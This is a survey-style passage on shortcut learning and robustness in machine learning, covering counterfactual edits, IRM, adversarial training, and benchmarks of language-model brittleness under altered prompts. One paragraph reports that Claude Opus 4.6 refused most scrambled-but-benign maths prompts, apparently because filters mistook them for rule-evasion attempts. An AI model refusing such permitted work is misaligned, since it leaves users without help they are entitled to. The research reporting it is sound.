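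Editing therefore weakens the cues that workers leave alone but may strengthen the ones they use to change the label. It also produces less varied text, because an edited item repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, while an ordinary set of the same size contained 60,200. If an edit takes as long to write as a new item, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They mention that Khashabi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for BoolQ, the yes-or-no question set.

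More varied edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely. Adding the rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and in some settings the rewrites worked better than edits written by people.

### A small dose of difficult items

Researchers can also use training to diagnose why a model fails. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a method that continues a trained model's training on a small sample of a challenge set. Training stops when the score on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the data. The researchers then test the model on both the original and the challenge items, and interpret the result as follows:

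- If the challenge score rises to meet the original score, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If the challenge score stays low, the model has a more basic weakness.
- If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict. For example, they may have different proportions of each label, or only one may contain a particular artefact.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested a large RoBERTa on reasoning about tables. Further training on 100 to 300 altered items improved its performance on altered items but worsened it on the original test sets.

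A higher challenge score after further training may not mean that the model has overcome the weakness being tested, because the challenge set may have shortcuts too. A model could learn to recognise the templates behind HANS, for example. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports that inoculation convincingly improves scores on challenge sets, but it also suggests that the further training may have fitted one model to artefacts of its challenge set. Testing the inoculated model on a different challenge set for the same weakness would help show whether it had overcome the weakness or learned the artefacts.

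### Training on items that fooled a model

In the Adversarial NLI study, RoBERTa did much better on the adversarial items after training on similar ones. This doesn't show whether the training items needed to be adversarial, since any extra items about similar passages might have helped.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which some workers were assigned to write questions that a model would get wrong, and others to write questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets than models trained on the ordinary questions, but they did worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources.

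This result limits the case for training on adversarially collected data, which Bowman considered promising even though he rejected such data for benchmarks. Questions that fool a model seem to share something besides difficulty, and training on them prepares a model for more questions of that type. They may also displace easier questions that are common in other datasets.

A few rounds of adversarial collection may be too few to close the gap. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) considers what would happen if collection continued for years while the model kept improving. Many rounds together might cover more of the skills a task requires. To make the question manageable, the researchers collected many small rounds of items about a fixed set of passages and tested models on new hypotheses about the same passages. An advantage on this test would support longer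 collection, but it would not show how well the models handle other passages.

### Training for the worst group

Researchers can also keep the training data and change the training objective. In worst-group training, they divide the items into groups, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. They then train the model to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest.

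Suppose that 1% of the pictures have an unusual background. A model that uses only the background is wrong on 1% of all pictures but on 100% of the pictures in the two rare groups. Another model is wrong on 5% of the pictures in every group. ERM selects the first model, while worst-group training selects the second, whose IID accuracy is four points lower.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to label the groups. Grunenwald and colleagues note that Group DRO, the worst-group method Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, needs these labels. A researcher who doesn't know about a shortcut can't define groups that expose it. A later method, JTT, avoids the labels by training a model with ERM, then training again with extra weight on the items the first model got wrong. Those items should include many that contradict the shortcut, but they will also include mislabelled ones.

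A large network can fit every training item almost perfectly. When it does, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the highest group loss leaves little more room for improvement than the average loss. Worst-group training then needs another restriction, such as early stopping, to have much effect.

### Penalising cues that change from place to place

For invariant risk minimisation (IRM), researchers divide the training data into environments that differ in how reliably a shortcut predicts the label, but they don't have to mark the shortcut in each item. The method is meant to keep only cues whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment.

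IRM treats a model as two parts. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. The goal is a low total loss, on the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises Rᵉ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all w′, for every environment e.

For example, suppose a shortcut gives the right label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best weight on a cue that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. A cue that is right 75% of the time in both environments has the same best weight, 1.10, in each. Φ can therefore satisfy the condition by keeping the stable cue and dropping the shortcut.

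Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so researchers use a penalty instead. They let Φ produce the prediction directly, multiply it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and measure how the loss would change if w moved:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

If a model uses only the shortcut and ERM trains it on equal amounts of data from the two environments, the weight is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The derivative is then about +0.14 in the 70% environment, where the weight is too high, and −0.14 in the 90% environment, where it is too low. The two derivatives cancel in the average, so ERM leaves the weight unchanged, but the penalty adds their squares and so moves the weight. The setting λ controls the tradeoff between low average loss and stability.

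### Invariant training on inference tasks

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on increasingly realistic inference tasks. In the simplest one, the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the correct answer is "entailment" if they match. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels and added a letter that agreed with the label 85% of the time on average. This made the added letter a better predictor than the intended rule.

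They then used BERT on SNLI items with an artificial marker that usually indicated the label. Finally, they used shortcuts already in SNLI and MNLI. To form environments for these, they trained a model to predict the label from the shortcut alone, sorted the items by whether its prediction was right, and mixed the two groups in different proportions.

| Task | Test items | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
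| Letters | As in training | 85.3 | 75.4 |
| Letters | Shortcut always wrong | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SNLI with a marker | Marker right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| SNLI with a marker | Marker always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| SNLI, cues in the hypothesis | Cue right | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| SNLI, cues in the hypothesis | No clear cue | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| SNLI, cues in the hypothesis | Cue wrong | 62.6 | 65.1 |
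| MNLI, word overlap (F1) | Cue right | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| MNLI, word overlap (F1) | No clear cue | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| MNLI, word overlap (F1) | Cue wrong | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The results on the letter task match the theory's prediction. With the artificial marker, IRM recovers less than half of the accuracy BERT lost. On items where the marker was always wrong, a BERT trained without the marker scored 88.9%. Training with the marker under ERM lowered that score by 9.7 points, and IRM recovered 4.3 of them.

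With the natural cues in SNLI, IRM gains 2.5 points when the cue is wrong and loses 6 when it is right. If the test items were mixed in the same proportions as the training data, overall accuracy would fall from about 89% to about 86%. Annotators agreed much less about the items on which the cue is wrong, so some of the remaining errors may come from the difficulty of those items. IRM did worse than ERM on HANS and about the same on Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's rewritten premises.

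Dranker and colleagues found that IRM works best with large training sets in which the shortcut is strong and affects most items. With less data, some runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy. They explain that ERM did better than expected in the marker experiment because relying mainly on the marker had little benefit. A BERT model without the marker gets about 90% of items right, while the marker is right only 80% of the time.

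### When the shortcut is the better predictor

A more recent study by Grunenwald and colleagues reports much larger gains. They tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots, creating a shortcut for each in three ways. They inserted words that usually matched the label, had a hidden common cause influence both the label and the inserted words, or selected items so that an existing feature of the text correlated with the label. At test time they reversed the shortcut.

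When the shortcut reversed, invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM. On book reviews with inserted words, for example, ERM scored 81.4% on data like the training data and 11.7% when the shortcut reversed, while IRM scored 75.8% and 67.2%.

The conditions favoured IRM. In the experiment with inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues gave 20% of the items a wrong label, which kept the real text from being an overwhelmingly good predictor. They also froze the language model that turned text into numbers and trained only a linear classifier on top. They warn that IRM may behave differently when the whole model is trained; Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT. When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM could not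 detect it and offered no advantage.

Two further experiments used more natural shortcuts. In one, the classifier predicted a person's profession from a biography, and the researchers resampled the data so that gender usually matched the profession. When they reversed this pattern, ERM averaged 43.4% over ten pairs of professions and IRM averaged 78.8%. IRM's gain over ERM was 43.9 points for the five most similar pairs, such as physician and nurse, and 26.9 for the five least similar, probably because gender is a relatively better cue when the texts are hard to tell apart.

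In the other experiment, 5% of the film reviews mentioned Morgan Freeman, whose name was associated with positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, whose name was associated with negative ones. ERM scored 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it was misleading. With a strong penalty, IRM scored 72.6% and 67.1%. But IRM's accuracy on the original reviews was 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ERM, so it had lost useful information along with the shortcut.

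As Li's two-cue model would suggest, IRM can help most when the shortcut is more reliable than the intended cue, and least when the intended cue is already stronger.

### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Domain generalisation benchmarks test models on data from sources outside their training set. According to Dranker and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that ERM beat every specialised method on such image benchmarks when researchers tuned it carefully and selected models properly. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM and similar methods also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts that includes language tasks.

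The natural divisions in those benchmarks may be poorly suited to IRM. Two hospitals or websites can differ in many ways while a shortcut remains equally reliable in both, in which case the penalty does not discourage the model from using it. Pooling several sources also helps ERM, since a cue that works in only some of them becomes a weaker predictor in the pooled data.

As of November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues still call the practical value of invariant risk minimization (IRM) heavily debated. They conclude from earlier work that it helps most when researchers design the environments to expose a particular shortcut. That makes IRM effective against a known shortcut but not a general replacement for empirical risk minimization (ERM).

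*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that the loss of IID accuracy follows from the goal itself, because a model can raise its IID accuracy by using any predictive pattern, even an unstable one. On that view, researchers should judge a model by its accuracy across changed conditions and rely on causes of the label, which still predict it when other things change.

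### Training on altered images

Adversarial training has produced the clearest success against a specific kind of failure. It minimizes the average of each item's worst loss over a set of permitted changes, rather than the average loss on the unaltered items. For each batch of images, a program searches for small changes that raise the network's loss as much as possible, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered images.

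*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports how this affects a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and on images that an adversary changed by up to a given distance, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. The last two rows describe an experiment on the training data.

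| Training | Ordinary images | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the stronger attack from zero to about 71% and shrank the gap from 95 points to 20. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4.4 points, nearly doubling the error rate there.

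### Predictive patterns that people can't see

The experiment in the last two rows tests an explanation for why ordinary networks are easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it stays correlated after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to the input. Ears and tails are plausible robust features for recognising a cat. A faint pixel pattern that is common in cat pictures would be useful but non-robust, because an adversary could erase it or add it to a picture of a dog. Training that lowers only the average loss does nothing to favour robust features over non-robust ones.

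To remove non-robust features, they started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took a random image and adjusted its pixels until the network's internal representation of it matched that of the training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted image should contain the features the robust network uses, while any other features come from the random image and don't predict the label.

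The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. It scored 48.2% under the weaker attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network, the new network had almost no resistance to attack. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data lack certain features. However, making those data requires training a robust network first, and the method recovers only part of that network's robustness.

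Their other experiment kept only the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers chose a different label, made a small change to the image that caused an ordinary network to give that label, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks full of mistakes, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

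| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, grouped into 9 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as another particular class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible features will call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. A network can score 43.7% only by learning from the added changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class.

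This is some of the best evidence for the ERM explanation. Non-robust features are shortcuts that work on the IID test set as well as in training, so a network that uses them is not overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no such features, and a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from those.

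### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and prove it for a simple case. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of d other features is a normal random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

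Each of the d features is a weak clue, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 features, η is 0.03. An adversary who can move each feature by 0.06 can almost always flip the sign of the average, so the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the average falls below 1%. The same change barely affects x₁, which is either +1 or −1.

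A classifier that combines all the features can't escape the problem. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. Since x₁ is wrong for 5% of the items, the classifier must get at least 80% of those right by following the weak features against x₁. After the attack, the items for which x₁ is right look exactly like these exceptions. The classifier therefore follows the weak features on at least 80% of them and gets them wrong. In general, a classifier with an accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

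δ · p / (1 − p).

When p is 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

This conflict is a property of the data distribution, so more data can't remove it. Consistent with this, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but lowered it with the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By one of its fitted curves, the image change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as that needed for one with 60% accuracy.

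The proof does not show that CIFAR-10 has this structure. It assumes that no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, but people recognise most photographs with or without the noise. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust. On that task, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy. The first case is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, and the second is what they call underspecification.

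### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Several other explanations depend less on patterns in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour of networks, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that less linear networks are not more robust. Other researchers have argued that any boundary between classes in a high-dimensional space must pass close to most inputs. That may limit robustness, but it can't fully explain the failures of ordinary networks, since adversarial training makes networks reasonably robust on the same images. Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one. This is compatible with the explanation based on non-robust features, because a learner that ignores those features gets less information from each image.

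In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are useful more broadly. They built datasets with only robust or only non-robust features, trained networks on them in several ways, some without labels, and compared each network with one trained the same way on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks trained with labels on non-robust features reached 64.5% of the performance of those trained on natural images. The figure fell to 7.4% for a method that learns by comparing altered copies of images, while robust features gave 77.5%.

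Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This partly supports the ERM explanation, because it suggests that what a network learns depends on the loss it is trained with. It doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, in which the features predicted the labels of new images. The researchers also found that a network trained on the "robust" images had limited resistance to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, when the change to each pixel was capped.

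A 2025 account locates the problem inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, works well on average because few features are active at once and the interference between them is small. An adversary can activate many overlapping features slightly. If feature i rises by δᵢ and overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ, the target changes by

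Σᵢ δᵢ εᵢ,

which can be large even if every term is tiny.

In experiments on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, a standard image network, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as ordinary images did. A method for separating overlapping features also worked better on robust versions of the network, which suggests that they have less superposition.

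Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, so they can't say how much of the network's adversarial vulnerability superposition causes. If they are right, making a network more robust lowers its accuracy because a network with less overlap can represent fewer features. Their account gives the data a different role but keeps the contrast between average and worst case, since ordinary training leaves in place interference that is harmless on average, and an adversary looks for the rare combination of features that makes it harmful.

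### Methods that help on one test and hurt on another

A training method that raises accuracy on one kind of difficult test can lower it on another. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared four changes to training across three tasks. For natural language inference, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI and measured its accuracy on SNLI, on challenge sets including HANS, and on SNLI items with small changes to letters or words.

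| Training | SNLI | Challenge sets | Altered SNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| With MNLI added | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| With randomly altered copies added | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
| With a correction for known shortcuts | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 |
| On the least predictable items only (AFLite) | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 |

AFLite, the filter that Le Bras and colleagues studied, produced the best average on the challenge sets and the worst score on altered items. On one part of HANS, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. Filtering seems to have lowered accuracy on altered items by many points, but the SNLI score of 62.6% probably exaggerates the loss, because it is identical to RoBERTa's score on the harder, filtered test set of Le Bras and colleagues, and AFLite scored 72.3% on one set of altered SNLI items.

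The benefit did not extend to other tasks. In question answering, filtering lowered accuracy on the original dataset from 63.8% to 49.6%, and on unfamiliar datasets from 32.9% to 21.4%. With handwritten digits, accuracy also fell on both the original and unfamiliar data. Models trained on a random sample of digits did better on unfamiliar data than models trained on a filtered set of the same size, so the smaller training set does not fully explain the drop.

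Some training methods improved accuracy on several tests at once. Adding five more question-answering datasets to the training data raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.9% to 42.7%, and on the original dataset from 63.8% to 65.1%. In digit recognition, training on copies of the images altered to raise the model's loss improved accuracy on ordinary digits, unfamiliar styles and adversarial examples. So broader training doesn't always lower accuracy on the original test, and adversarial training can sometimes help with more than the attack it targets.

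### Why the repairs are narrow

The successes support the ERM explanation. Training on similar rewritten reviews raised a network's accuracy on them from 55.7% to 92.0%, and different training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 71%, so the architecture or the difficulty of the items can't have caused the whole gap. Memorised test items can't explain these gains either, because the researchers compared networks trained differently on the same task.

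One would also expect this limited transfer if training still minimises an average. Adding edited reviews creates a new training distribution, and a model can again lower its loss by using any pattern that works there, including the editors' habits. Adversarial training covers only the permitted changes, and IRM can remove only the cues that vary between the environments it receives. In each case, researchers must specify in advance which differences should not matter, and a test can introduce one they left out.

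But the ERM explanation doesn't predict how far a repair will extend. After training on 6,600 edited inference items, a model could in principle have learned to compare the two sentences properly, which would also have helped on HANS and the negation test. Such a rule would presumably have fitted the edited items at least as well as the one RoBERTa learned. Explaining why RoBERTa learned a narrower rule also requires underspecification and some account of which rules networks learn most easily.

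The methods also differ in how they affect IID scores. Adding the rewritten reviews to the small network's training data did not lower its accuracy on ordinary reviews, so it did not need its original shortcuts to get a good IID score. IRM and adversarial training usually did lower the IID score. A drop is expected when a shortcut carries information that the model can't get another way, but it could also mean that the methods remove useful cues along with the misleading ones, as happened with the actors' names.

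## Whether larger models and models that reason close the gap

The networks in the last section were mostly small, and each learned one task from one dataset. Today's language models are far larger, learn from much of the public web, and can write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers have altered benchmark questions to test whether these models still depend on a question's form. The gap has closed for some kinds of alteration but not others.

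### What "IID" means for a language model

A language model may answer MNLI questions without having trained on MNLI's training items. The test set is then not a random sample from the model's training distribution, so it isn't strictly an IID test set. By Langford's guarantee, the score is still a sound estimate of accuracy on questions like MNLI's, as long as nobody used the test items to build the model. For these models, the gap is the score on a benchmark's ordinary items minus the score on altered ones.

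However, there is less reason to expect shortcuts in a model that never trained on the benchmark's dataset, because learning the dataset's artefacts would not have lowered its loss, as it did for BERT. A model can still learn some of these artefacts, because developers sometimes add benchmarks' training items to its later training and copies circulate on the web. Some cues also work in ordinary text, where people use "not" to contradict each other.

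The ERM explanation also applies to pretraining itself, which minimises the average loss per token:

R̂(f) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p_f( xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ), summing over t = 1, …, n.

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_f is the probability the model assigns to it. A kind of text that makes up a millionth of the training data gets about a millionth of the weight in this average. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* that pretraining and later fine-tuning both reward average performance and do nothing explicit to make a model robust.

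This version of the explanation is harder to test. Researchers can count the MNLI training items that contradict a shortcut, but they usually can't count the misspelled arithmetic problems in a company's private collection of web text. That makes it easy to blame almost any failure on rarity after the fact.

### Size and the older tests

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, measured the effect of model size when researchers still usually fine-tuned each model on one dataset. They collected the pairs of training and test sets that papers from 2020 to 2022 had used to study robustness, then trained 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

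On 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test set and lost at most three points on the shifted one. Other tests remained difficult. For each test, the table shows the best score by a model that reached at least 85% on the ordinary test set, and that model's gap.

| Test | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited by experts | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences, milder version | 85.0 | 8.8 |
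| SQuAD with distracting sentences, stronger version | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BoolQ contrast sets | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| HANS, word overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, complete unit | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS | 50.9 | 42.2 |

PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, and the model has to decide whether they are paraphrases.

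The edited film reviews had almost stopped being a problem. The distracting sentences that lowered the scores of Jia and Liang's models by an average of 29 to 39 points now lower the best model's score by less than 10. But each row gives the best of many models on that test, which makes the models look better than they are. On HANS, chance differences between training runs had already changed BERT's word-overlap score by 50 points. And if the HANS scores cover both halves of the test, a model could reach 70% with only about 40% accuracy on the items where the shortcut fails.

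Gupta and colleagues found that larger models did better overall on CheckList, a collection of very simple tests of separate skills, but that scores levelled off as size increased. The models were trained to recognise duplicate questions. All of them scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but one scored only 51% on CheckList. On several CheckList tests, a larger version of a model did at least 10 points worse than a smaller one. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models did no better than an older one with 11 billion.

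Better data may have mattered more. After training on WANLI, a more carefully built inference dataset, the 11-billion-parameter model maintained its accuracy on all parts of HANS. But it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set, which left less room for a drop.

They also tested Flan-T5, another model with 11 billion parameters, on the contrast sets, giving it eight worked examples per task. It was much more consistent than Gardner and colleagues' models on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but its consistency was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, its ordinary scores were better than those of the earlier models, but its consistency did not rise by as much. Flan-T5 had already been trained on the training items of all these datasets, so these results don't show how a model would perform on tasks that are new to it.

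### Altered reasoning problems

As models began to solve school mathematics, researchers started testing them on altered problems. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates that generate new versions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%. MATH-Perturb (2025) compared simple and hard edits of competition problems.

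Golsefid later tested newer models on the same 100 GSM8K problems. A language model wrote edited versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473. The table shows accuracy on the unedited problems and scores for six kinds of edit that don't change the correct answer. The edit scores give more weight to answers on heavily edited problems.

| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
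|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Changed layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background text | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models lost almost nothing on the first five kinds of edit. Of the weaker two, GPT-4o mini was especially vulnerable to extra text and Phi-4 mini to noise. All the versions derive from 100 problems, so the effective sample is much smaller than 4,473. The problems are also easy, and the strongest model tested dates from 2025.

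Developers have since replaced all the models tested in these studies of altered problems, including those from early 2026, so the failures seen in those models may no longer occur in the strongest systems.

### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest closed models (ones outsiders can query but not download) in this group of studies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It applied 13 alterations to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Some reverse the letters of each word or the order of the words. Others interleave two problems, write the text in a zigzag across a grid, or redefine words so that "most" means "least". A program can undo every alteration exactly, and the prompt explains any rule a model needs to decode the text.

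GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All the models did fairly well with redefined words. The open-weight models did worst on text broken into single characters, and two of them scored zero on some of those alterations. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

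Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open models. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to Claude refusing most of the prompts that required it to manipulate symbols. They suspect that safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round the model's rules, but they did not test this. Their chart marks refusals and failed answers the same way, so it doesn't show how much of the 52% came from each, which makes the drop poor evidence about Claude's reasoning.

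The open models' losses are also hard to interpret. An answer counted as wrong if it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and decoding a scrambled problem uses some of those tokens. The alterations also require a model to decode the problem as well as do the mathematics. The researchers point out that a person could do the decoding with pen and paper, but a model that fails at it isn't necessarily using a shortcut to solve the problem.

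### Typing errors

Typing errors lower the scores of even strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and to 56.9% with swaps. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" left it at 84.0%, so longer prompts don't explain the drops.

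Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the fact that models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so a typing error can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. In a small control experiment with 100 items per task, errors typical of scanned documents broke up words even more than swaps did, but they lowered the GSM8K score of Llama 3.3 70B only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. The researchers think the pieces left by scanning errors follow patterns that the model has seen before. This would fit the broad form of the ERM explanation, in which training does little for rare inputs.

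Some of the edits, however, change the question, so part of the measured gap on GSM8K comes from a fault in the test. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the correct answer changes but the answer key does not, and a model that reads the new number accurately is marked wrong. In four open models, 77% of previously correct GSM8K answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the original quantity from the altered text.

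Larger models lose less accuracy. With neighbouring-key errors, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.3 70B lost one point on a sample of 100. With swaps, the 8B model lost 28 points and the 70B model lost 13.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of model size on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many points each model lost to the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

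| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added phrases | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
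| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model lost between six and ten points to typing and spacing errors. These figures exaggerate the typical loss because they reflect the most damaging edit of each kind, much as Jia and Liang used the worst sentence. Claude lost only about two points on MMLU from typing errors alone.

### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A low score on altered questions could mean that the questions are difficult or that the model is sensitive to their form. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by giving a model many versions of each question. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

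Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, based on the share q of each question's versions that it gets right. The second part measures how much the answers vary between versions of the same question, and equals the average of q(1 − q) over all questions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

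Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in brittleness, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose both are 80% accurate. One gets every version of 80% of the questions right and every version of the rest wrong. Its total variance is 0.16, and none of it is brittleness. The other gets 80% of the versions of every question right. Its total variance is also 0.16, but all of it is brittleness.

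Brittleness accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Each question is compared with versions of itself, so the selection of difficult questions doesn't alone explain these figures. In a check of sampled edits, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

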